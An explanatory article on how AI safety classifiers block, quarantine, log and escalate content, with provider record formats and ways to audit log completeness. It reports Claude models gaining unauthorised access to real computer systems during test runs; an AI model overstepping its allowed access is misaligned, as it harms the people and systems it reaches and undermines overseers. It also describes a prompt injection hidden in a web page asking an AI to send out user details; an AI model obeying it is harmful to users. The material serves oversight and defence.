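# Escalation and incident reporting for blocked or quarantined content in AI assistants

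## What happens when an AI assistant's safety system blocks something?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a large language model, which generates text in reply to text, and a product built around it. The product includes a safety system made up of automated checks, mostly separate from the model, for content that the company forbids, such as help with weapons or threats against a person. When a check finds such content, the system may block the request or the answer. It may also record what happened and refer the case to a person.

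Most of these checks are safety classifiers, automated models that score how likely a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange is to break a rule. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once, each for one kind of harm, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). A simpler check is hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material and gives a yes or no instead of a score. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also uses blocklists and reasoning models, according to *Transparency & content moderation*.

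Suppose Ruth lent money to a former business partner who no longer answers her calls. She has been asking an assistant about small claims courts, and then she types, "He's going to pay for this. Find out when he leaves the house in the morning." A classifier that sees only this message scores it 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company has set the system to flag messages that score 0.50 or higher and block those that score 0.80 or higher, so Ruth's message reaches the model with a flag.

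The 0.62 is the classifier's confidence that the message breaks a rule. Severity is a separate measure of how bad the harm would be, so a classifier may give a mild insult a high confidence score and a murder plot a much lower one. Products differ in which of the two measures customers can adjust. In Microsoft's Foundry, a platform on which other companies build assistants, the setting for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence is a severity level. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists three levels: "low" catches content of low severity and above, "medium" catches content of medium severity and above, and "high" catches only the most severe content.

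### Where the checks run

Ruth's assistant is an agent, which means it can use tools such as web search as well as write, so more can go wrong. Microsoft supports checks at four points: the user's input, the tool call (what the agent proposes to send to a tool), the tool response (what comes back) and the final output.

All four checks run in Ruth's case. The input check has marked her message and let it through. The model proposes a web search for the man's name and street, and the check on tool calls allows it. The search returns three pages, one of which contains hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to send the user's personal details to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in outside material to redirect the model. The check on tool responses withholds that page, and the model starts its answer from the other two. When the answer reaches the time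 the man usually drives off, the score rises to 0.86 and the system stops the answer.

*MAS-Guard* (2026), a research design for guarding single agents and groups of agents, checks events at the same points and also when a new tool is registered. It intercepts each event before anyone sees it or any software acts on it. Several specialised checkers run in parallel. Because every check requires a model call, eligibility rules skip trusted or irrelevant events.

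Checking an answer while the model is still writing it is harder than checking a finished text. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer as it streamed out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt alone and then keeps evaluating the answer in the context of that prompt. This context might matter in a case like Ruth's, where a man's departure time is unremarkable on its own but more worrying when the prompt includes "he's going to pay for this".

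How much of this protection a product has depends on its configuration. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's own set of controls fully overrides the underlying model's set. If a customer sets the model's controls to scan for violence, but the agent's controls cover violence only in the user's input and the final output, then nothing scans the tool calls or tool responses for violence.

Some checks run later and across many conversations. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns that are not clear from any single moment. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to monitor agents that operate a computer and to spot possible hacking. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of trouble at the account level. Anthropic says this can catch automated influence operations, for example, where each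 post may look ordinary. These checks come too late to stop an answer the user already has, but they can start an investigation or lead to action against the account.

### Flag, block, quarantine and model refusal

Ruth's first message received a flag, which marks something as needing attention whether or not the system stopped it. Microsoft's platform offers this as a setting called "annotate", along with a stronger setting called "annotate and block". Customers can choose either for a model, but only "annotate and block" for an agent.

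When a classifier blocks a request to Claude, the model has no part in the decision. The developer's program receives a normal, successful response instead of an error, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The block can come before the first word or partway through an answer, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial text. Developers can also have a different Claude model answer the blocked request, which is called a fallback.

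The label "refusal" is confusing here because in a model refusal, the model itself declines as a result of its training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but still to discuss violence as history or news, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). If Ruth's model had replied that it would not help track a man's movements, she would have been just as disappointed, but this could have happened without a classifier firing, and the safety system might have logged nothing. Anyone who counts "refusals" in a company's data has to find out whether the company means model refusals or blocks by the safety system.

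Quarantine means keeping content where the user, the model or other software can't reach it until a person or program decides what to do with it. The web page with the hidden instruction is quarantined from the model. Google does much the same with email. If a user asks Gemini to summarise several messages and one contains a malicious prompt, Gemini leaves that message out and displays a notice that it excluded some content for security reasons. Pydantic, which makes software tools for building agents, offers a component that replaces a high-risk tool result with a fixed notice, so the original text never reaches the model.

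Quarantine can also keep content from the user. If Ruth's company hides the whole chat from her history until somebody has reviewed it, the company still has the chat, but she can't reopen or share it. Other products handle flagged chats more openly. ISMS Copilot, an assistant for information-security work, keeps the thread for auditors and stops the user from deleting it, a rule it sets out in *Why flagged conversations cannot be deleted*. With Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring assistant, a parent can still find flagged content in the child's chat history.

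A quarantine may last only seconds. For some requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI holds the answer while a further automated check runs, then either continues the answer or withholds it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that the on-screen notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

### The action, the record and the escalation

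When Ruth's score reached 0.86, the safety system did three things. It cut off the answer and showed a fixed notice. It recorded a safety event, a machine-readable entry for that one decision, with details such as the time, the score and the rule. It also escalated the matter by putting it in a queue for a more careful check, in this case by a human reviewer. The three often happen together, but a system may block an answer without recording it, or record an event that no one reads.

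Ruth's first message, at 0.62, led to a record and nothing more. The system stopped nothing and told nobody.

A safety system can also act without reporting anything, as when a simple blocklist drops a request and keeps no record of it. Something close to this can happen with OpenAI's monitor for agents that run on its Astra models. The monitor pauses or ends a chat when the agent may have misread its instructions, for instance while moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that for customers who use a setting called zero data retention, the company can't explain in detail what the monitor detected, and the chat can't resume. These customers know that the system acted but have little to review except the agent's work.

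In an ordinary pause, the escalation goes to the user, who reads the findings, compares them with what the agent was supposed to do, and either lets it continue or leaves it stopped. A pause doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. Organisations that also want to alert someone else can subscribe to a webhook, which automatically sends a message to their own server. They have to set this up separately, but the monitor stops chats with or without it.

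Escalation without blocking or quarantine usually starts with a person. Anyone who sees a shared ChatGPT conversation can report it, even if no classifier has flagged it. OpenAI examines these reports with automated systems and a trained team, as it describes in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

An escalation's usefulness depends partly on who receives it and in what form. When Khanmigo flags something, a teacher or parent gets an email. If the flag is severe enough and the school district has opted in, designated administrators get one too. Khan Academy clearly labels serious issues in the administrators' emails, but its alerts to teachers use the same format regardless of severity, so teachers have to open each one to learn whether it is urgent.

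### Four meanings of "incident"

Three safety events happened during Ruth's afternoon: the flag on her message, the withheld web page and the blocked answer. The company's software groups them into one case, which is the unit a reviewer works on. A case usually covers an account or a conversation.

The reviewer can then follow the process that OpenAI describes for real cases. Trained staff read the flagged activity with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, because automated systems may detect a signal without capturing intent. They can dismiss the case, send it for more detailed review, or ban the user. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

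Ruth's reviewer reads the earlier messages about small claims court and sees that she needs someone to hand the man his court papers before he leaves for work. The reviewer dismisses the case and restores the chat to her history. If she had been banned, she could have appealed, since both OpenAI and Anthropic accept appeals. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users can also request a review if their own account is in good standing but their organisation is on hold because of unusual activity.

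When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

People who work on AI safety use "incident" to mean a safety event, a case, or one of two narrower things. The first is a case that someone has judged to involve real or potential harm, or a failure of the safety system itself. The second is a legally reportable incident, which meets the definition in a particular law, and those definitions differ. Ruth's afternoon involved three safety events, one case and no incidents in either narrower sense. If the hidden instruction had reached the model and her details had gone to a stranger, the company would have had an incident in the first narrower sense, and its lawyers would have had to work out whether any law required a report. Two companies could publish "three incidents" and "none" for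 identical events, and both would be using the word in an accepted sense.

### When the classifier is wrong

The block on Ruth's answer was a false positive, harmless content that the system flagged. The opposite error, harmful content that it missed, is a false negative. Invented counts for 100,000 exchanges show how the two relate:

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 499 | 659 |
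| Not flagged | 40 | 99,301 | 99,341 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags, here 160 of 200, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 160 of 659, or about 24 per cent. The classifier flags only 0.5 per cent of harmless exchanges, but these outnumber harmful ones by about 500 to 1, so roughly three of every four flags are on harmless exchanges like Ruth's.

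A higher threshold would spare some of those people but miss more harmful exchanges. If it cut false positives to 100 and the harmful exchanges caught to 120, precision would rise to 55 per cent and recall would fall to 60 per cent. In a live product, the 40 misses at the original threshold are the hardest figure to obtain, because nobody reads the 99,341 exchanges that the system let through.

A false-positive rate of half of one per cent is realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers* tested many combinations of thresholds for the prompt and answer classifiers in a system aimed at chemical weapons. It chose the combination that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false positives on real multi-turn conversations, and allowed up to 5 per cent for single questions. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's website, the finished system raised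 the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

Companies sometimes deliberately accept far more false positives than that. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, because it had judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon and it did not yet have a classifier that could precisely separate such requests from harmless ones. The block included what the company calls a safety margin, content that is very likely benign but close enough to dangerous content to be blocked too. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published in August 2026, reports that biology fallbacks to the less capable model fell by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests after the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it.

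That figure counts blocks, so a drop could mean that the classifier blocks less harmless content or that it misses more harmful content. Anthropic did check that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a figure for this.

Anthropic's pricing also suggests which categories have more mistaken blocks. The company charges developers for requests blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those were biology, work on competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. Cybersecurity blocks were free, presumably because too many of them still affected people doing legitimate work.

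## What does the system record about a block?

When the safety system blocked Ruth's answer, it wrote a safety event. An invented version of that record, in JSON (a text format that pairs field names with values), could look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "evt_7f31",
  "time": "2026-11-12T15:42:08Z",
  "conversation_id": "conv_2210",
  "account": "acct_9c4e",
  "stage": "final_output",
  "category": "violence",
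  "score": 0.86,
  "threshold": 0.80,
  "classifier_version": "violence-14",
  "policy_version": "2026-10",
  "severity": "high",
  "action": "block",
  "model_requested": "assistant-large",
  "model_answered": null,
  "content_ref": "store/88a1"
}
```

The `event_id` identifies this one decision and `time` shows when it happened, so an engineer can find the matching entry in another log. The company's software uses the `conversation_id` to group the block and the other two events of Ruth's afternoon into one case.

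The `account` field holds a pseudonym for Ruth, a string that doesn't contain her name or email address. A reviewer can use it to check whether the same person has triggered blocks in other conversations.

The `stage` shows which of the four checks fired. Without it, nobody could tell whether Ruth or the model wrote the alarming text. The `category` names the kind of rule. The system blocked the content because its `score` of 0.86 was above the `threshold` of 0.80. The classifier and the policy have separate version fields because a company can retrain a classifier without changing its rules, or vice versa.

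The company sets `severity` to "high" whatever the score, because helping someone to ambush a man outside his house could get him killed.

The `action` field should record what the system actually did, which may differ from what it tried to do. OpenAI's safety alert record, for example, has a field named `request_paused`. According to the documentation, a value of "true" means that OpenAI registered a block on the request, but doesn't confirm that the response stopped. A reviewer who assumed it had stopped could close a case while an agent was still deleting files.

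If another model takes over after a block, `model_requested` and `model_answered` differ. In Ruth's record, `model_answered` is null (empty) because no model finished an answer.

Finally, `content_ref` points to the text instead of containing it, so the company can let an analyst count blocks without giving them access to Ruth's chat. The pointer has to lead to everything the classifier read. On Claude's apps, the checks cover memory, files, search results and content from connected services as well as the latest message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, and a reviewer who opened only the user's latest message would see nothing wrong.

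### What a developer receives from Claude

A business that builds on another company's model receives a response instead of a record like Ruth's, and has to make its own record from whatever the response contains.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the response to a blocked request had HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and a `stop_reason` of "refusal". An object called `stop_details` held the refusal's category and a short explanation. Anthropic tells developers to display the explanation but not to write software that depends on its wording, which may change.

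The June documentation listed four categories: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" for work on competing AI models, and "reasoning_extraction" for attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. If a block fits none of these, the category is null. Developers should treat null as a normal value rather than a gap that Anthropic will fill later. A dashboard that drops rows with a null category will undercount blocks.

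A null category can also leave a developer unsure whether a classifier fired at all. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers, a model refusal can carry the same stop reason as a classifier block, and the category shows which classifier fired.

If the developer has set up a fallback, Anthropic's API (the interface between the developer's program and the model) reruns the blocked request on another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, within the same call. This way, people with harmless requests can still get an answer. The response names the model that answered and includes a marker of type "fallback" where that model took over. A usage record called `usage.iterations` lists every attempt. In Anthropic's example, Fable 5 read 535 tokens (short units of text) and wrote none, and Opus 4.8 then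 read 412 and wrote 264.

This usage record lists the attempt that the classifier stopped as an ordinary "message" entry and the fallback model's attempt as a "fallback_message" entry. The "fallback_message" entry shows that the fallback model ran, but it appears even if that model's own classifiers also block the request, so the developer has to check the stop reason to find out whether the model answered.

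### Why later turns carry no marker

After a conversation falls back once, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, because the blocked text is still in the history and Fable 5's classifiers would probably block it again. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. To do this, the API stores the name of the model that answered and a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the earlier part of the conversation, which it uses to recognise the conversation without storing the messages themselves.

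On these later turns no model declined anything, so there is no handover to mark:

| What happened on the turn | Fallback marker | Entries in the usage record |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | No | "message" for Fable 5 |
| A classifier blocked Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 answered | Yes | "message" for Fable 5, "fallback_message" for Opus 4.8 |
| The API went straight to Opus 4.8 | No | "fallback_message" for Opus 4.8 |

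Software that looks only for the marker will confuse the top and bottom rows. Bricken and colleagues recommend the usage record as the reliable check on every turn. They warn that analytics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback model answers.

Invented numbers show how wrong. A business has 100 conversations of ten turns each and requests Fable 5 every time. In five of the conversations, a classifier blocks the third turn. Opus 4.8 answers that turn and, if sticky routing works every time, the seven after it:

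- A report based on the requested model credits Fable 5 with all 1,000 answers. It actually gave 960, and Opus 4.8 gave 40.
- A report that counts markers finds five answers from Opus 4.8 and misses 35.
- A report that treats every "fallback_message" entry as a block finds 40 blocks. There were five.

The first mistake could lead the business to blame Fable 5 for weak answers that came from an older model. The last makes the classifier look eight times as active as it was. To avoid both, the business needs to record blocks separately from the models that answered.

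Inspect, a model-testing tool made by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), logs both the requested model and the serving model. It also records sticky turns, with an empty list of handovers. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refused test item typically scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Researchers who don't log refusals could therefore mistake a safety block for a lack of ability.

### What Anthropic has changed since June

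The format now covers more models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and has a fifth category, "general_harms", for other parts of the usage policy. Sticky routing at first applied only to answers that arrive all at once, but it now applies to streamed answers too.

The most useful change for record-keeping is that Anthropic's fallback marker now includes a `trigger` field for the category of the block that caused the fallback, although the field can be null. In June, the marker included the names of the two models but no reason for the switch, so the category was missing when a fallback succeeded. Inspect's documentation still describes the category as unavailable when a fallback answers, so businesses that rely on third-party tools should check whether the new field reaches their logs.

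Anthropic now advises developers to log one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model. Ordinary monitoring tracks error codes, so it misses a block that returns status 200. In batch processing, where a developer submits many requests together, a blocked request comes back with the result type "succeeded".

### How other providers report a block

Microsoft, Amazon and Google each return different details:

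| | Claude | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Gemini on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a block | Status 200, stop reason "refusal" | Status 400 for a blocked prompt | "BLOCKED" beside the filter that fired | Finish reason "SAFETY" for a blocked answer |
| Confidence | No | No | None, low, medium or high | Score from 0 to 1, and a level |
| Severity | No | Safe, low, medium or high | No | Score from 0 to 1, and a level |
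| Threshold | No | No | Filter strength | No |
| Version | No | No | Guardrail ID and version | No separate filter version |

The Microsoft and Bedrock columns describe the filters for content such as hate and violence. Other filters can return different fields.

When a filter blocks a prompt, Microsoft returns status 400, which means something was wrong with the request. A Microsoft sample shows the results for each category inside the error. A business that used both Foundry and Claude and counted only errors would find Microsoft's blocked prompts but miss all of Claude's.

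For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, Microsoft's annotations give a severity level and whether the filter blocked the content. For prompt attacks, they give only whether the filter detected an attack and whether it blocked the content. Microsoft says a business can override the usual set of controls for a single request by naming a different set in a header. Two identical prompts sent to the same model can therefore get different treatment. Microsoft's sample response doesn't include the name of the set in force, so the business has to log the header itself.

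Bedrock is Amazon's platform for running models from several companies. Its response format, described in AWS's *apply_guardrail*, lists the filter's confidence next to the filter strength, a setting that determines how confident the filter must be before it blocks. Of the four formats, this one comes closest to recording a score beside its threshold. It includes the version of the customer's guardrail but has no separate field for the version of the classifier behind it.

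Bedrock also reports how much of the text it checked. Ruth's record lacks this field and probably should have it, since a clean result on 4,000 of 10,000 characters is weaker evidence than a clean result on all of them. A business can also request results from most filters even when they detect nothing, which it needs to study what got through.

Google gives the most detail about the content itself. An example in its *Safety and content filters* shows a blocked answer with a probability score of about 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of about 0.43, so the filter rated the harm as almost certain but of medium severity. Google doesn't update these filters for a model version it has already released, so the exact model version also identifies the filter.

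The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. A filter that is off returns no ratings, so a business that has never changed the settings has none to log.

The format varies even within Google. A request blocked in the Interactions API, another way to reach Gemini, fails with a 400 error and a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak". The sample error in Google's *Safety settings* has no scores.

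A request can also pass through two companies' safety systems. Google hosts Claude models for its cloud customers and uses its own classifier, separate from Anthropic's filters, to check the images they send for suspected child sexual abuse material. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows this classifier returning a `blockReason` field in place of Anthropic's stop reason. The page spells the code for prohibited content in two ways, so developers should test it before they write software that looks for an exact match.

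### What the business and the provider can each see

When Claude's classifiers block a request, the business using Claude learns at most the category. Anthropic keeps the score, the threshold and the classifier's version. If users complain about mistaken blocks, the business can count and report the complaints, but it can't tell whether the blocked requests scored just above the threshold, at say 0.81, or far above it, at 0.99.

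An Amazon service launched in June 2026 divides the information differently, leaving the business to record the threshold and the action taken. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a check that a business can run at any step of an agent's work. The check returns a number between 0 and 1 but never blocks anything. The business decides what score is too high and what to do about it, as AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains. In AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, a text scores 0.8 for violence and 0.2 for hate, and the result contains no threshold because Amazon doesn't set one.

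Amazon calls this number a severity score but says a higher value means a stronger match to the category, which sounds more like a confidence score. If a business copied it into the `severity` field of its own record, reviewers might see the most obvious cases before the most dangerous ones.

The provider may not know which person is behind a request. OpenAI asks businesses to send a `safety_identifier` for each user and blocks that identifier from its models after a high-confidence violation. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company can't currently unblock an individual identifier. If a business accidentally gave two customers the same identifier, both could lose access.

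Some blocks cannot be traced to a single message. OpenAI may temporarily revoke an organisation's access to certain models when suspicious cybersecurity activity in its traffic exceeds a set threshold. The organisation's requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`, and the first to fail may be harmless.

To contest a block, a business has to match its own record to the provider's. When benign work is blocked repeatedly, OpenAI asks for the exact safety message, the model and product, the date, time and time zone, and the request ID. A business that didn't save the request ID will find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

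The person using the product usually sees the least. Claude's apps show a notice when they switch models and label the answer with the model that wrote it. When OpenAI began rerouting some flagged requests in Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said that an alpha version of one Codex client had such notices and that the other clients would get them within days. Until then, a user of another client could presumably get an answer from a different model without knowing.

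### What the logging standard covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for the data software records about its own operation, so that one monitoring tool can read logs from many systems. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for the conversation, the requested model, the model that responded, the reason the answer ended and the number of tokens. They also include fields for an evaluation's name, score and explanation, which a business could use to record a classifier's score.

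The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no field for a safety threshold, a severity level, a policy version or a decision to block. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August.

Even the existing fields may not show that a fallback model responded. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* (April 2026 text) requires software to record the requested model if it is available, but only recommends recording the model that responded. It also recommends naming each entry after the requested model. If a request to Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, a log that follows the standard can therefore list only Fable 5.

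The error field has a similar problem. It applies only when an operation ends in an error, which would happen with a blocked prompt on Microsoft's platform but not with a blocked request to Claude. The Claude block would appear only in another recommended field, which records why the answer ended.

Recording the text of prompts and answers is opt-in because it is likely to contain personal information. Ruth's record is consistent with this, since the event holds a pointer to text stored elsewhere.

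Microsoft has filled some of the gaps with its own extension. Its software can record each safety check as a separate entry under the operation it protects, with a decision and any number of findings. Microsoft's sample records a decision to deny and a finding of hate speech with high severity and a score of 0.95, but it doesn't include a threshold. The finding's event type contains Microsoft's name, so a tool built for another company's logs may not recognise it.

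### Why the threshold and version have to be in the record

A reviewer can't tell from the score alone whether the system worked as configured. Suppose a reviewer at Ruth's company finds a harmful answer that scored 0.74 and reached the user. If the threshold was 0.80 that day, the system worked as configured, and the company may want a lower threshold. If it was 0.70, the system should have blocked the answer, and an engineer needs to find out why it didn't.

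The threshold for flagging a message also determines which messages the log includes. The company now records messages that score 0.50 or higher. If it used 0.60 in the spring, the spring log has no messages that scored between 0.50 and 0.60, and an analyst who didn't know about the change might think borderline messages had suddenly become common.

The classifier version matters because the same score from two versions can mean different things. Suppose the company wants to raise its blocking threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 and checks how many of its last 1,000 blocked answers it would have let through. It finds 200 with scores below 0.85, or 20 per cent. But 180 of those came from an old version that produced 500 of the blocks and often scored answers just above the threshold. The current version produced the other 500 blocks, and only 20 of them scored below 0.85, so the change would release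 4 per cent of its blocks.

A company that keeps a dated record of every change could sometimes work out these values from the time of the event. This fails when the company releases a new version to some users before others, or when a customer changes the controls for a single request, as Microsoft allows.

The policy version is just as important for judging whether a block was a mistake. If Ruth's company decides in January that its assistant may help people serve court papers, some blocks that reviewers approved in December would be false positives under the new rule. Anthropic changed both the rules and the classifier when it revised Fable 5's biology safeguards. A customer that had logged only "bio" and a date could have seen its fallbacks drop without being able to tell from its own records whether its users or the classifier had changed.

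## How can an auditor know the record is complete?

Even a well-designed record doesn't help an auditor find cases the system never recorded. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap of this kind in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

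The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received nothing from those platforms. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

### What the later search found

Anthropic could investigate because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that people had sent in those months, with instructions to flag harmful biological content:

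- Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
- Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them.
- Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the company can find weaknesses.
- Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for good or harm. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

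The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this evidence. By Anthropic's account, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. Their questions would have been among the 378 transcripts, where everyone was asking dangerous questions. Staff read only 30 of these. If 34 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

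Sonnet 5 may also have missed some conversations entirely. It searched what people wrote, and a harmless-looking question can get a dangerous answer.

Anthropic said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because its February report hadn't considered the feedback platforms.

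The same Risk Report gives another reason to expect more gaps. It describes misconfigured filters that were meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data. The filters removed none of those transcripts for several generations of models before anyone noticed (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

### Telling a quiet day from a broken logger

During the gap, the safety log for the feedback platforms would have looked just like the log of a platform where nobody asked anything dangerous. An internal or external auditor needs a way to tell the two apart.

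The most direct way is to send content that should produce an event and check whether the event appears in the log. A company can choose a harmless phrase that its classifier always flags, send it through every route to the model several times a day, and raise an alarm if no event appears within a few minutes. This tests the path from the request to the log. A realistic test prompt also tests the classifier's judgement, but if no event appears, engineers have to work out whether the classifier or the logger failed.

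Planted prompts need the same settings as the traffic they represent. A test from an ordinary customer's account could have passed every day of Anthropic's gap, because the setting affected other traffic. Anthropic had also overlooked the feedback platforms in its February report, so its engineers might not have thought to plant a test there.

In a sense, the contractors were already running one. As red-teamers, they were asking dangerous questions as part of their job, and Sonnet 5 identified 378 of their transcripts as alarming. An empty log from them should have looked wrong to anyone who opened it.

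Reconciling counts depends less on guessing where to test. The company compares the number of requests with the number that a classifier checked, and the number of high scores with the number of events in the log. Here are invented figures for one day at Ruth's company, which records every score of 0.50 or higher:

| Route | Requests | Requests checked | Scores of 0.50 or higher | Events in the log |
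|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 600,000 | 600,000 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Business customers | 350,000 | 350,000 | 1,700 | 1,450 |
| Contractors | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The website's numbers match. For business customers, 250 events were lost between the classifier and the log. For contractors, no classifier ran. A company that compared only the last two columns would find the missing 250 events but not the missing classifier, because both columns are zero for contractors.

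The count of requests should therefore come from a system that the safety settings can't affect, such as billing or the servers that run the model. In Anthropic's case, comparing that count with the number of classifier runs would have shown roughly 400,000 exchanges a day on the feedback platforms and no runs.

Some monitors check only a sample, so the auditor has to know the intended share. Mowshowitz writes that one of Anthropic's internal monitors covers 25 per cent of the prompts and answers in which a coding agent's tool call might take an impactful action. It should check about 2,500 out of every 10,000 of these. A count of 2,460 would be ordinary variation, but 2,000 would mean something had gone wrong.

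An alert that fires when no events arrive is simpler to set up. If a route normally produces 12 events an hour, and they arrive independently, the chance of an hour with none is about 6 in a million, so an engineer should get a call. On a route that averages one event every two days, about 61 per cent of days have none, and the company would have to wait about ten days before the silence was good evidence of a fault.

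Such an alert also needs a period of normal operation for comparison. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, the events never started, so there was no drop to detect.

The gap would have been much easier to close if separate switches had controlled blocking and logging. A company may have good reasons to turn off blocking for some people, since red-teamers can't study a model's answers if a classifier keeps blocking them. It has far less reason to stop recording what the classifier would have done. If someone does turn off logging, a second log that the switch doesn't control should record the change. Mowshowitz wants a loud alarm whenever anyone disables a monitor.

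To address a related problem, Anthropic has since started building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It has also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its most advanced models.

A complete log is of little use if nobody reads it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and Mowshowitz says it began that review only after events at OpenAI. A follow-up letter from US Representative Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully, including whether it can now affirm that there were no other incidents.

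### How a hash chain reveals a deletion

An insider who deletes an event may also be able to change the counts. Append-only storage, which allows new entries but not changes or deletions, makes this harder. An auditor can detect such tampering with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash calculated from its own content and the previous entry's hash.

A toy version uses simple arithmetic. Start at 0, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the event's score in hundredths and keep the last two digits. If the web page withheld in Ruth's case scored 0.93, her three events give this chain:

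| Event | Score | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag on Ruth's message | 0.62 | 0 × 7 + 62 = 62 | 62 |
| Withheld web page | 0.93 | 62 × 7 + 93 = 527 | 27 |
| Blocked answer | 0.86 | 27 × 7 + 86 = 275 | 75 |

Suppose an employee deletes the second event to hide the prompt injection. The blocked answer now comes directly after the flag, so an auditor calculates 62 × 7 + 86 = 520 and expects a hash of 20. The log has 75, so the auditor knows something has changed.

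A careful insider would replace the hash 75 with 20 and recalculate every later hash. The company can guard against this by regularly sending its latest hash to someone outside its control. If the auditor already has the 75, the rewritten chain won't match it. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which has so many possible outputs that finding a different entry with the same hash is impractical.

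The chain protects only events that enter it. Throughout Anthropic's gap, a hash chain could have been perfectly intact.

However, the chain can still work after the company deletes users' text as planned. Ruth's record holds a pointer to her conversation, and the company could add a hash of the conversation beside it before deleting the text. The auditor would then be unable to search the text again, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 5, so it matters who keeps the text and for how long.

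### Why Anthropic began keeping business customers' text

Many businesses had zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. If the same arrangement had applied to the contractors, Anthropic would have had nothing to search.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended zero data retention for the company's most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them, and could keep them longer if a safety investigation or the law required it. Customers who already had zero data retention could keep it for older models.

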